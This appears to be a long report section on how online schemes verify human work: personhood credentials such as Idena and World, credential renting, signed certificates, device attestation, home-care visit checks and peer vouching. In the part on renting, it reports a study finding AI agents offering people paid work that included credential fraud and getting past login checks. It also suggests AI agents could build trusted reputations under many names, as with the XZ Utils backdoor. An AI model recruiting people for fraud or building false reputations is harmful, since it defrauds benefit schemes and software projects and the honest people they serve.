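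A person can write up an AI's ideas in her own words, or have AI write up hers, so it helps to judge a text's ideas separately from its wording. Desai and colleagues asked AI models to do this. When people had written stories from an AI's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI 98% of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon did so only 30% of the time. Current models can therefore detect AI-generated ideas to some extent, though their accuracy depends heavily on which model a school uses.

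Which part matters depends on why a scheme asked for the text. An English test assesses the wording, so even light AI polishing defeats it. A research paper matters mainly for its ideas, so a scientist who has AI translate her own findings has arguably done the work. A letter of remorse is supposed to show that the offender thought about the harm, which is why the New Zealand judge objected to one that read as if a chatbot had written it.

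A volunteer's log is different because it describes work done somewhere else. A woman who spent 80 hours at a food bank may ask a chatbot to write up her notes because her English is weak. A detector would be right to flag the log as AI-written, but an official who took the flag as proof of fraud would reject a true claim. Someone who never volunteered there could invent a log by hand and pass every test of human authorship.

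Writers also need to know the rule on AI before they start. The Caine Prize announced its AI policy only after Kundizeza had won and faced an accusation. On Humanly, the person setting a task decides in advance whether writers may polish their text with AI, ask a chatbot questions, do both or do neither, and the platform stores that choice with the record. Anyone who reads the certificate later can judge the writer by that rule.

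## What does proof of personhood prove, and how has it failed?

An online scheme can try to stop one person from claiming a hundred times even if it has no way to verify who did the work. Survey companies, colleges and benefit agencies usually do this by collecting names and identity documents. Supporters of proof of personhood want to do it without names, by giving each living person one credential that reveals only that the user is a real person who has not already claimed.

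### How a personhood credential works

Adler and colleagues based their 2024 proposal on two things that AI could not do: turn up somewhere in person and break modern cryptography. A typical system works in four steps:

1. To enrol, a person gives an issuer, such as a government office or a company, evidence that she is real. The issuer checks that it has not given her a credential before.
2. Her phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of verified people and keeps as little other information about her as it can.
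3. When a website asks for proof, her phone shows that it holds the secret key to some entry on the list, without revealing which one.
4. The phone also combines her secret key with the website's name to make a code. The code is the same every time she visits that website and different everywhere else. The website can therefore refuse her a second account, but two websites that compare codes cannot tell that they share a visitor.

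Credentials should also expire or require a fresh check from time to time, so that a stolen or sold one stops working.

The third step uses a zero-knowledge proof, the method that Condrey applied to typing records. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls that look identical to him have different colours. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers he is sure that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. A personhood credential uses mathematics in a similar way to convince a website that the visitor holds one of the keys on the list, without revealing whose key it is.

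Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, so a website that accepts five issuers might let one person open five accounts. Adler and colleagues defend this because they think a handful of identities is too few for large-scale deception, and they worry about how much power a single issuer would have.

### Four ways to enrol

The cryptography ensures that each entry on the list counts only once, but whether each person has only one entry depends on how the issuer enrols people.

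| Method | Example | What prevents a second enrolment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government document | The EU's digital identity wallet | The state issues one set of identity data per person | People without documents cannot enrol |
| Body scan | World's iris scan | The system compares each scan with all earlier ones | Everyone has to trust the maker of the scanner |
| Puzzles that everyone solves at once | Idena | Nobody has time to solve several sets | AI may learn to solve the puzzles |
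| Meeting other people | Registration by a group of local participants | Nobody can be in two places at once | It is hard to organise, especially outside cities |

Identity documents are the simplest way to prove personhood where a state has already enrolled its population. EU law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital wallet by December 2026, with identity data that are unique within that state. An issuer elsewhere that checks documents remotely would face the same problem as the American colleges, where thieves enrolled with stolen Social Security numbers.

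World, formerly Worldcoin, scans eyes instead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded it. The user shows her public key to a scanner called the Orb, which photographs her eyes and face. Buterin (2023) explains in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* that the Orb checks that she is a living person and turns the pattern of her iris into a code. Two scans of the same eye never produce exactly the same code, but the codes are far more alike than codes from two different people, so the system can recognise someone who comes back. According to World's description, quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb sends the encrypted images to her phone and then permanently deletes its copies. World says it has verified about 18 million people.

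People can verify each other's personhood by meeting, without documents or scanners. Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, describes a proposal in which four randomly chosen local people would register each newcomer together. BrightID holds its meetings by video call, a weaker test now that AI can generate a moving face.

When Buterin wrote, neither World nor Proof of Humanity, a system that uses uploaded videos, was seeing many AI-made fakes. He attributed this to how cheap and easy it was to hire low-wage workers to sign up instead. Paid sign-ups had already caused problems on Idena.

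### How organisers took over Idena

Idena launched in August 2019 as a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Each verified person was supposed to have one account, one vote and an equal reward in Idena's own digital currency.

Every one to three weeks, all members logged in at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle, made by members themselves, showed a set of photographs in two orders, only one of which told a sensible story. A few quick people may have managed two accounts at once, or very rarely three. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, in *Compressed to 0*, report that bots never succeeded in creating accounts between the launch and May 2022.

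Idena also tried to deter people from selling their accounts by locking up a fifth of everything an account earned. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw this money, but doing so closed the account. A seller who had kept a copy of the key could take the money straight after the sale and leave the buyer with nothing. Even if the seller was honest, the buyer still had to pass a puzzle session every few weeks.

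Organisers got round this by hiring people instead of buying their accounts. The recruits solved the puzzles, while the organisers held the keys and collected the rewards. Some organisers altered Idena's software so that participants never saw their own keys. The first clue was a growing number of accounts that sent their earnings to the same address at the same moment, which suggested that one program controlled them all. In December 2020 a Russian organiser told Idena's team that he had found more than 500 people willing to take part for payment in local currency. An Indonesian organiser had more than 1,400 paid accounts. An Egyptian organiser shared images of children taking part, and it is unclear whether they were paid or thought it was a game.

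Idena first tried adding warnings to the puzzle pages, which made little difference. In March 2021 it let accounts join a pool openly. A pool's operator collected its members' rewards, but the pool had only one vote. This revealed the hidden groups, as Idena had hoped, but it also made them cheaper to run, because an organiser now had to keep only one program running for the whole pool instead of one for each account. The share of accounts in pools of more than 15 grew from 22% in June 2021 to 61% in May 2022, while the share held by people on their own fell from 62% to 27%.

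Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 largest pools and found signs in all of them that an outsider held the members' keys. Payments between pools showed that some had the same owner, so the 31 pools belonged to 23 entities. By May 2022 these entities, fewer than 0.6% of those in the network, controlled at least about 40% of accounts and the distribution of about 48% of rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

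The ledger shows who controlled the accounts but not what the participants had agreed to. Some may have happily handed their keys to an operator in return for a share. Ohlhaver and colleagues doubt it, partly because they found no advertisements for such a service and no complaints about one. This is weak evidence, since satisfied customers don't complain. Organisers with about 14% of the accounts admitted paying people, which is stronger evidence. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman both hold its currency, but the findings reflect badly on Idena, so that interest probably did not shape them.

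The rule of one vote per pool saved the network. Because of it, people with a single account had about 89% of the votes, though they held only 27% of the accounts. In May 2022 they used those votes to replace equal rewards with rewards that also depended on the money locked in an account.

### The market in World IDs

World has faced reports of a similar trade. In May 2023 a Chinese news outlet said sellers were offering iris scans from Cambodia, and possibly Kenya, for less than $30. According to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem*, the outlet did not establish whether the scans were genuine or whether anyone had used them to register. World denied having a problem with black-market scans, though it said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* describes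 allegations that speculators persuaded people in both countries to sign up and then sell their World IDs and digital currency for cash. Together, the reports are good evidence that a trade existed, but they do not show how large it was.

One countermeasure is to let people enrol again and cancel their previous ID. As with Idena's locked money, a seller could then take the payment and cancel the ID she had sold, so buyers would offer less. Buterin notes that this works only if sellers know about it and can easily reach an Orb. Ohlhaver and colleagues believed that World had not yet introduced it as of December 2023.

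World also tested a face check called Face Auth, which compares a new picture of the user's face with the one from enrolment before it unlocks the ID. World claims in The Defiant's *Worldcoin pilots face auth account verification to prevent fraud* that this stops anyone except the person who enrolled from using the ID. But Ohlhaver and colleagues quote World's technical documents, which concede that nobody can fully trust a user's own phone to run the right program or supply genuine camera images. Fraudsters appear to have exploited the same weakness in India's attendance app.

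Face Auth should work well against a stolen phone and fairly well against a buyer in another country. It does little to stop renting, because the owner is willing to look into the camera. Idena's recruits passed a live test every few weeks for as long as organisers paid them.

Ohlhaver and colleagues report that organisers in Idena began hiring people only after its rules had made buying accounts unattractive. If the same happened elsewhere, they conclude, a fall in credential sales could simply mean that credentials were being rented instead, which is harder to see.

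### When renting pays

Credential renting means that a verified person lends or sells the use of an account or keys to someone else. An organiser gains from it when

*benefit from one credential − cost of managing it > rent.*

The owner of a credential will rent it out when the rent is worth more to her than her time, her risk and what she could gain by using the credential herself. Many of Idena's recruits probably knew little about the system, so using their own credentials was worth almost nothing to them.

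Idena's median reward was $14 per account per session, and a session took at most half an hour. The median wage for half an hour's work was about 36 cents in Indonesia and $1.09 in Russia. An organiser who paid each participant $2 a session would keep $12 per account, or $6,000 a session from 500 people, less the cost of running the pool. Even when the reward fell to about $2, it covered local wages.

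Suppose a fake account costs one cent to create in a scheme without a personhood check, while a scheme with a check forces the organiser to rent a credential for $5.

| Benefit from one account | Profit with no check | Profit with a rented credential |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10, such as a fake review | $0.09 | Loss of $4.90 |
| $3, such as a survey payment | $2.99 | Loss of $2 |
| $14, Idena's median reward | $13.99 | $9 |
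| $200, such as a monthly benefit | $199.99 | $195 |

Proof of personhood completely stops cheap abuse but barely affects the most expensive kind, in which an organiser recruits real people to make claims. It still limits the scale of that abuse, because an organiser who can recruit only 500 people can make only 500 claims.

Two design choices could make renting credentials more attractive. If a website lets each person open four accounts, renting one credential gets an organiser all four. If 20 schemes accept the same credential, an organiser who rents it once may be able to claim from all of them. Supporters of these systems want wide acceptance, but it makes each credential more valuable to rent. Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* quotes World's hope that its system might one day lead to a basic income funded by AI, which would leave plenty for an organiser and a credential's owner to share.

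A work requirement can make it even worse. Suppose a scheme pays $300 a month to residents who volunteer for 80 hours. A woman whose time is worth $10 an hour would give up $800 to earn $300, so she wouldn't apply. An organiser who can produce the evidence with AI for a dollar could offer her $150 for the use of her identity and keep $149. She could fake the evidence herself, but she might not know how, or dare to do it alone. She would pass the personhood check, since she is a real person claiming once.

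Cryptographers have proposed ways to make renting out a credential riskier for its owner. In one, anybody who rents the credential could steal the owner's secret from it, so she would have to trust the renter. In another, a credential used too often in one place would reveal its owner's name. Both are still only designs. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) describes a study by Mehta that found a market for this kind of help already exists. On one website, AI agents offered people work that included credential fraud and getting past login checks, and the median payment was $25.

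### A person may vouch for a machine's work

Porcelli, an independent researcher, proposes a part of the web in which a person is behind every visitor and every website. Once per period, a user's EU identity wallet would show their identity data to an issuer, which would sign a batch of digital tokens without seeing them, like signing a slip of paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. A website could check the signature on a token, but the issuer could not tell whose token it was. The user's browser would use up one token to start a visit to a website, and publishers would get a badge for their websites in a similar way.

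The number of tokens would limit how many visitors one person could pretend to be, but only if wallets allowed each person just one pseudonym with the issuer. Today's wallets allow more, so a person could create several and collect a batch of tokens for each.

Even a perfect limit would prove little about the work. Porcelli acknowledges that "a page a person vouches for may be written by a machine". The design also deliberately lets people send software to browse on their behalf, and a website could not tell whether a visit came from the person herself, a program she had chosen to use, or a program run by somebody who had rented her tokens.

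For the food bank letter, a personhood credential would settle the first of the five claims, that the claimant is a real and distinct person. It would not show that she was at the food bank or did any work there. The student who hands her course to an AI agent would also pass, because she is a real and distinct person too.

Personhood systems are also moving towards openly verifying AI agents. In October 2026 World launched tools for banks that combine liveness checks, credentials and verification of AI agents (Singal, 2026: *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). Adler and colleagues had suggested something similar, so that a marketplace could accept an agent if a real person was responsible for it. This helps a bank check whether an agent has a customer behind it, but it would show a school or court only that a person had sent an agent in their place. Adler and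 colleagues accept that a website which bans such delegation would struggle to detect it, and suggest looking for signs such as an account active at all hours.

### Why a limit may still be worth having

Supporters don't claim that personhood credentials prove effort. They argue that much online deception depends on one person posing as thousands, and that limiting each person to one credential would prevent this even if some people lent theirs out. In 2017 bots sent nearly 18 million comments to an American government consultation on internet regulation. If every comment had needed a credential, whoever was responsible would have had to recruit a huge number of willing people. Bans would also last longer, because a banned person could not keep returning to a website under new names.

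Idena supports this argument better than its reputation suggests. The Russian organiser had to find and pay hundreds of people, while a bot operator on a network with no limit on accounts could have created as many in an afternoon. Organisers with about 40% of the accounts took about half of the rewards, which is bad, but on an unprotected network a single operator might have taken nearly all of them.

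A per-person limit is more useful when an organization knows little about its participants. A state Medicaid agency already has names and records for its claimants, so an anonymous credential would add little. An online volunteering platform or a survey company that recruits strangers around the world has much more to gain, and could perhaps stop collecting passports. Adler and colleagues warn that an extra check on aid recipients may cut fraud, but extra paperwork also tends to keep eligible people from receiving help.

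### Privacy, exclusion and power

An iris code reveals less than a photograph, but people cannot change their eyes as they can a leaked password. Buterin notes that anyone who scanned a person's eye could check World's database to learn whether she had enrolled. He also thought the codes might reveal something about sex, ethnicity or health, though he judged the overall risk acceptable. The Conversation is more sceptical, pointing out that users have to trust World to delete or protect what it collects.

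World has also paid people in its own currency for enrolling. *Paying for Iris Scans*, by the American privacy group EPIC, describes this as part of a wider rush by companies to buy personal data for AI. Payment makes consent harder to judge, because $30 matters far more to a poor person than to a rich one, and it attracts the people organisers could hire most cheaply. Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that some governments had restricted World's data collection, saying it broke local laws, and that some had later lifted the restrictions. World was still expanding in 2025, when Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* reported that it was opening six stores in the United States.

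Government wallets carry a different privacy risk. In Porcelli's design, a state that ran the issuer, or obtained its records, would know who held tokens and how often they collected them, but not which websites they visited. From 24 December 2026, EU rules will require any organisation that asks a wallet for data to register first, which should at least reveal who is asking.

Better privacy also makes renting harder to detect. Ohlhaver and colleagues could trace Idena's organisers because its payments were recorded on a public ledger. In Porcelli's system, nobody could connect a token to its owner, whether it was rented or used honestly, because the issuer would not see where people used their tokens and websites would not see who had collected them.

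Any enrolment method leaves some people out. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to obtain or keep one. Someone without a suitable phone could not use an EU wallet. World's method avoids documents, but it had only a few hundred Orb scanners in 2023, and Buterin doubted that everybody would ever have one within five kilometres. He also worried about people a scanner rejects by mistake, because a system that gives only a yes or no result could exclude them from online life altogether.

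The issuer's power over the list is the hardest problem to fix with better engineering. A dishonest maker of Orbs could add any number of people who don't exist. A government could withdraw a dissident's credential, deny credentials to a whole group, or force citizens to enrol with keys that it holds itself. In another paper called *Personhood Credentials*, Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 people about such systems. The participants were wary of unknown risks, but suggested government supervision of issuers and regular biometric checks. These measures would make it harder to pass a credential on, but would also give the state more control and require people to hand over biometric data repeatedly.

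Allowing several competing issuers would spread power among them and let people use another if one refused them. But it would weaken the limit of one account per person, because a website that accepted both a government wallet and a World ID would let each person open two accounts. An organiser could also rent two credentials from every recruit.

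## Do signatures from institutions, devices and peers make a record trustworthy?

A personhood credential can show that a claimant is real, but another source, such as the food bank, her phone or a fellow volunteer, has to confirm the hours she worked. AI can imitate a letter or photograph from any of these sources but not a digital signature, so standards bodies, camera makers and software developers have built systems that sign records. A signature shows who issued a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record was true when the issuer signed it.

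### How a digital signature works

To sign its records, a food bank first creates two linked numbers, a secret key that it keeps and a public key that it publishes. When the coordinator confirms that a woman volunteered for 8 hours, a program reduces the record to a short code that would be very different if a single character of the record changed. The program combines this code with the secret key to make the signature. To check the record, an official enters it into another program with the signature and the public key, and the program accepts them only if all three match.

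If the woman changes 8 hours to 80, the signature check fails. Even with a language model that can write a perfect letter, she cannot make a new signature without the secret key, which today's computers could not work out from the public key in any useful amount of time.

The official also has to know that the public key belongs to the food bank, because anyone can create a key pair and put a charity's name on it. Websites solve this problem with certificates. The lock icon in a browser depends on a certificate, which the site has to renew regularly and can lose, as heise online's *Photo news* explains.

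### One certificate from issue to checking

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, calls signed records of this kind verifiable credentials. Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0*, describe three roles, the issuer, the holder and the verifier, which correspond closely to the attester, the claimant and the relying party. Open Badges, a common format for digital course certificates, has followed the W3C model since its third version. 1EdTech's *Open Badges Specification* (2024), from a body that sets standards for education technology, illustrates it with Maya, who has completed an introductory course in web testing at a community college:

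1. The college writes a record that names the course and the issuer. It refers to Maya by an identifier that she controls, because several people may share an email address and students often lose theirs when they leave.
2. The college signs the record, and Maya stores it in a digital wallet, which is an app for such credentials.
3. Maya applies for an advanced course elsewhere and has to prove that she finished the first one. Her wallet sends the certificate with her own signature, which shows that she controls the identifier in it.
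4. The new course provider's software checks both signatures and whether the college has revoked the certificate.
5. The provider decides whether it trusts this college to judge who has learned web testing.

Cryptography cannot show that a signed claim is true. In *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0*, a late draft of the W3C standard, Sporny, Longley and colleagues (2024) point out that verifying a credential "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". Anyone can issue an Open Badge, and 1EdTech gives the example of a developer who awards herself one for an app she has built. Her badge passes every technical check, as would a certificate from a charity like the one the Illinois florist set up to sell letters.

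Signed certificates would still help honest people. A charity that has closed cannot confirm that someone volunteered there, but an official could check its signature as long as a record of its public key survived. Under Britain's abandoned settlement plan, signed certificates would have spared some migrants from tracking down their old hosts.

The college can also revoke a certificate, for example if it later discovers that Maya cheated. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) describes how. The college publishes a long list of zeros and ones in which each certificate has its own position, and it changes Maya's zero to a one. A checker downloads the whole list, which has at least 131,072 positions, and looks up hers. If each certificate had its own web page instead, the college could see when an employer looked Maya up and probably which employer it was. A list with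 few revocations compresses to a few hundred bytes, so it downloads quickly.

A certificate can be revoked even if its holder did nothing wrong. If a thief copies the college's secret key, he can issue any number of certificates that pass the check. The college then has to revoke the genuine ones too and sign them again with a new key, although the students' qualifications remain valid.

### Institutions that sign false records

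The director of the Connecticut kitchen, who allegedly sold letters for $1,000 each, could have signed them with a secret key as easily as with a pen. Training schools have sold false records on a much larger scale. The first phase of Operation Nightingale involved false diplomas bought from accredited Florida nursing schools, according to the *2023 Operation Nightingale Enforcement Action* (2023) from the US health department's inspector general (HHS-OIG).

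A second phase produced another large case. In June 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Florida announced in *Owner of Two South Florida Nursing Schools Pleads Guilty* that Carleen Noreus had admitted her part in selling false diplomas. According to trial evidence, she was responsible for 2,956 of them between April 2018 and October 2025, a period that ended more than two and a half years after the first arrests in Operation Nightingale. About 2,274 of the buyers, or 77%, passed the national licensing exam. Some had perhaps learned nursing in other jobs, but a pass rate that high means the exam did little to stop people who had skipped the clinical training.

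Valor Security, a sham safety school in New York, issued false safety cards to roughly 20,000 people between December 2019 and April 2023, according to New York Construction Report's *Manhattan safety training firm, president plead guilty in construction death case*. One of them, a construction worker named Ivan Frias, fell to his death from the 15th floor of a building site in 2022 without having had the required 40 hours of training. The company's president was sentenced to a year in jail, 100 hours of community service and the forfeiture of $100,000 (about $5 per card), according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *Statements from Manhattan District Attorney Bragg and DOI Commissioner Strauber on Sentencing* (2025).

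Paper cards sometimes contain clues that the issuer is dishonest. *Brooklyn Man Sentenced to Six Months in Jail*, from the Brooklyn District Attorney's Office, describes an authorised safety trainer who did not provide the required training. The case began when the city's housing authority noticed discrepancies in some cards during a routine check. Software that fills in and signs every card correctly would remove such clues.

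The City (2023) reported that New York's buildings department had invalidated about 6,000 cards from one training firm after an audit raised questions about its training. With a published status list, every site could have refused those cards the same day. Workers who had really attended would have lost their cards too, as they presumably did. People who buy false cards are an unreliable source of information. When the Manhattan district attorney's office helped to offer free training to workers who would testify about where they got them, about two dozen responded.

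Supervised tests depend on the examiner in the same way. *Former Massachusetts State Police Sergeant Sentenced to Six Years in Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts) describes a police unit that tested lorry and bus drivers. Between 2019 and 2023, Gary Cederquist, who ran the unit, and his co-conspirators gave passing scores to at least three dozen applicants, some of whom had not taken the test. Cederquist accepted a snowblower worth nearly $2,000 from one and a driveway worth over $10,000 from another. A few dozen false passes in four years were probably too few to noticeably change the state's pass rate, which was normally 41% to 48%, although an examiner who passed everybody would have attracted attention.

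Carelessness can produce as many doubtful certificates as bribery. PRS Legislative Research's *CAG Report Summary* lists problems that India's national auditor found in a government scheme meant to train and certify about 13.2 million people. Training agencies had used the same photographs as evidence for different courses and had edited others. Records showed one inspector visiting several states in person on the same day. Only 13% of trainee batches in the main programmes since 2018 met the biometric attendance rule. Ajith Athrady reports in the Deccan Herald that the trainer's identity number was blank or zero for batches covering about 6.1 million certified people.

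A blank trainer number field does not prove that nobody taught the course. But signing those certificates would have proved only that the scheme issued them, which nobody disputes. A digital system could help more by not issuing a certificate until someone enters a valid trainer number.

Anyone relying on a record could accept signatures only from issuers on an approved list, provided somebody audits the issuers. Such a list favours large organisations, and the small charities that already struggle with paperwork would be the most likely to be left off.

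### Phones and cameras that sign

Relying parties can avoid some of these human weaknesses by taking evidence straight from a device. Most recent phones contain a protected chip that holds a secret key, and the maker vouches for that key. In device attestation, a server sends an app a fresh random number, and the phone returns a signed statement that includes this number, the app's identity and whether anyone has altered the phone's basic software. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old statement.

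This check should defeat a copied app like the one officials suspected in Jaisalmer, because the copy would have a different identity from the ministry's app. But it may also reject honest workers whose phones are old or have been repaired with unofficial software, and such phones are presumably common on a rural work scheme.

C2PA, a standard developed by a coalition of technology and media companies, attaches a signed history to an image file. Some cameras follow the standard and sign each photograph as they take it, and editing programs can add entries about later changes.

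Nikon (2025) added image signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025 and had to suspend the service within about a week. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that a photographer, Adam Horshack, found a flaw that let the camera sign an image it had not taken. He later got it to sign an entirely AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon revoked every certificate it had issued and told users that the credentials on their existing pictures no longer proved anything, which left honest photographers without proof too.

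Even after Nikon revoked the certificates, a camera that already had one could go on signing images until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service. Programs that check signed images could look for revoked certificates but didn't by default, so the pug image passed until Horshack switched that check on. Nikon could not change other developers' software, and Horshack thought the company had done everything it could. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check automatic.

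Even a flawless camera signs whatever is in front of it. A woman could visit the food bank for five minutes, pick up a crate, have a friend photograph her and go home. The photo would be unaltered, and its record of the time and camera would be correct. Measuring depth can reveal that a camera was pointed at a flat screen, but a staged scene has real depth and would pass that check.

### Home care visits in the United States

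Americans have tested device records on a large scale in home care. Medicaid pays attendants to help older and disabled people wash, dress and eat at home, and KFF's *Understanding Medicaid Home Care Amid CMS Focus on Potential Fraud and Abuse* (2026) estimates that over 5 million people use Medicaid home care. Usually only the attendant and the patient see a visit, and some patients have dementia. In 2016 Congress therefore required states to introduce electronic visit verification, which must record the type of service, who gave and received it, the date, the place, and the start and end times.

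HHS-OIG's *Colorado Could Improve Its Electronic Visit Verification System* (2026) describes how the state checks visits by care attendants. The attendant logs in on arrival and out on leaving, either through an app that uses the phone's location or by calling a number that recognises the patient's telephone. Before the state pays, software compares this record with the care company's bill. According to the auditors, it matches the company, the patient, the type of service and the date. They do not mention it matching the length of the visit, and they also found bills for too many units of care.

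The company can also type in a visit by hand, for example when the attendant has no working phone. This exception is reasonable, but a typed entry is a statement by the party that wants to be paid. The auditors found manual entries, visits missing from the system and location alerts that nobody had reviewed. They asked Colorado to return an estimated $8.0 million to the federal government and set aside another $45.7 million for review. The faults they found in bills included missing background checks and excessive rates, so these sums do not measure how many visits never happened. Colorado disagreed with most of the findings.

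New York had a larger gap. Today's General Counsel's *Electronic Visit Verification Compliance Signals Heightened Oversight* cites a 2024 state audit, which found that New York had paid $14.5 billion for personal care without the verification required by law. The audit covered more than $31 billion in payments made over slightly more than two years. Many of the unverified visits probably took place.

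There is weak evidence that verification deters fraud. Convictions involving personal care attendants fell to 298 in fiscal 2024, from an average of well over 400 a year between 2015 and 2022, before the system was fully in place. Their share of all convictions by Medicaid fraud units also fell, from 43% to 36%, so a general slowdown in prosecutions does not fully explain the drop. However, KFF's figures do not show why convictions fell. The number of convictions depends on how many cases investigators pursue, and a conviction in 2024 may concern visits from years earlier.

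The reliability of a visit record also depends on the rules about who can change it. According to the Office of Senator Schmitt (2026), a group of senators wrote in July 2026 about whistleblower reports that questioned whether systems consistently preserve location data and edit histories. A signature made on the phone at login would expose later changes, but an attendant could still log in, do no work for three hours and log out.

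### Peers who vouch for each other

A fellow volunteer knows whether someone spent the morning sorting vegetables, which a phone cannot detect. Some cryptographers want to turn this kind of knowledge into signed records. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) observed in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* that most digital identity systems rely on institutions such as national ID offices, which leaves open who checks those institutions. They reviewed systems that rely on members' judgements instead, including voting and vouching.

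Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, combine trust from institutions and peers. An authority issues each person a personhood credential, and people then give each other relationship credentials, which are signed records of reputation and real-world dealings. Zero-knowledge proofs let a holder show that she has these credentials without revealing everything in them.

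OpenVTC's *Personhood Credential (PHC)*, part of the documentation for a related project, describes how such a proof could work inside a community. A member can prove that another member signed a relationship credential for her and that both belong to the community, without revealing either person's identifier. An agency could use this to learn that two verified people had worked beside a volunteer. But it could not contact them to ask what she did, so hiding the witnesses' identities would also protect any who lied.

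Peers are much better at confirming some facts than others. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) argues that acquaintances can confirm that someone has a trait or a relationship, because they can see it, but not that she lacks a second identity, because she can hide it from them. Similarly, a colleague could reliably confirm that a volunteer worked a Saturday shift but would not know whether she had claimed the same hours from another scheme, which only a shared register could show.

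Open-source software projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, have a practical need for vouching. Their maintainers could once assume that anyone who sent a working change had spent time understanding the program. AI can now write a plausible change in minutes, while a volunteer may need an hour to find out that it is wrong. Spence's model predicts this loss of signal when everyone can produce the same work with little effort.

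The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released a tool called Vouch in 2026 for this reason. A project that uses it keeps a list of people a trusted contributor has vouched for, and it can automatically close submissions from everyone else. The tool does not try to detect AI. People on the list may use AI freely, but they risk their reputation if they submit bad work.

Someone can spend years building a reputation in order to abuse it. In 2024 an engineer discovered a hidden back door in XZ Utils, a compression program that many Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had put it there after more than two years of useful work, which had persuaded the program's maintainer to share control. Other accounts, which may have been fake, had pressed the maintainer to accept help. One impostor had to do all that useful work, but AI agents could now do it under many names at once.

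### Collusion and newcomers

Suppose a community admits anyone with three vouches. If members can vouch as often as they like, three friends can admit a thousand invented people in an afternoon. If each member can vouch only twice a year, the friends have six vouches, enough for two false accounts in the first year. Those accounts can then vouch too, so the group grows from 3 to 5, 8, 13, 21 and, after five years, 35. If new members cannot vouch, the group reaches only 13 in that time.

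Communities can require a personhood credential from each new member, which forces friends who cheat together to find or rent real people. They can also penalise members who vouch for a cheat, for example by removing their own right to vouch. This helps the community trace a group from the first member it catches, unless the vouches are anonymous.

These limits also make it harder for honest strangers to join. A woman who has just moved to a city and speaks little of its language may not know three members, and a member who could lose her own standing has good reason to refuse someone she has met once. People tend to know others like themselves, so a community that starts out narrow will probably stay narrow even if nobody intends it. OpenVTC lists other ways to admit people, including identity documents and meetings in person. A software project could similarly accept one small change from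 a newcomer and let her earn a vouch by discussing it, but this takes time, and projects stopped accepting work from strangers because they didn't have enough of it.

### What a cheat has to do now

A signature changes the cheapest way to cheat, and the change depends on who signs.

| Who confirms the hours | Forge | Bribe | Steal a key | Stage a scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned letter | Very cheap with AI | Not needed | No key to steal | Not needed |
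| Institution | Only by creating an issuer that others trust | One corrupt official is enough | Allows unlimited certificates until someone notices | Turn up and do nothing |
| Device | Needs a technical flaw, as in Nikon's camera | Whoever can enter or edit records by hand | Hard if the key is in a protected chip | Often the cheapest method |
| Peers | Invent the peers, if nobody checks that they are real | A friend may sign for nothing | Take over a trusted member's account | Rarely needed |

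In the earlier example, with a $2,000 penalty, it took about a 40% chance of being caught to deter the woman from using a one-dollar AI letter, but only an 8% chance to deter her from buying a letter from a real charity. If officials accept only letters signed by a known charity, she has to buy one, so an 8% chance is enough to deter her, even though the signature cannot show whether the charity is honest.

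One signed photograph would change her choice much less, because staging it takes a few minutes. A scheme could require a picture at the start and end of each of 20 four-hour shifts. If each of the 40 trips took her half an hour, worth $5, staging them all would cost her $200, and a 30% chance of being caught would be enough to deter her. But honest volunteers would also have to take all 40 pictures, and someone whose phone failed once could lose a morning's credit.

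A friend's signature might be easy to get, which leaves the threshold at 40%. It would be harder to get only if the friend had something to lose by signing, such as her own place in the scheme.

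## How strict should checks be?

Requiring 40 signed photographs would deter more cheats than requiring one, but it would also deny credit to more honest volunteers. Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims, 50 of them fake, and uses a check that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly rejects 8% of honest claims. The check rejects 45 fake claims and 76 honest ones, so only 37% of the claims it rejects are fake.

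Honest claims outnumber fakes by 19 to one here, so wrongly rejecting a small share of honest people produces more rejections than catching a large share of cheats. This result changes quickly with the share of fakes.

| Share of claims that are fake | Fakes stopped | Honest people rejected | Share of those rejected who were cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 79 | 10% |
| 5% | 45 | 76 | 37% |
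| 20% | 180 | 64 | 74% |
| 50% | 450 | 40 | 92% |

The same check can therefore suit one scheme and harm another. California's community colleges estimated that 34% of their applicants in spring 2025 were fake. At that rate, 85% of the people this check rejected would be cheats. Volunteering schemes have no comparable estimate.

A check also becomes less fair as it deters cheating, because honest people make up a larger share of those it rejects. If the Los Rios college district had used the hypothetical check while suspected fraud there fell from 64% to 12% of applications, the share of rejected applicants who were cheating would have fallen from 95% to 61%. An office that has deterred most cheats therefore has good reason to review its rejections more carefully.

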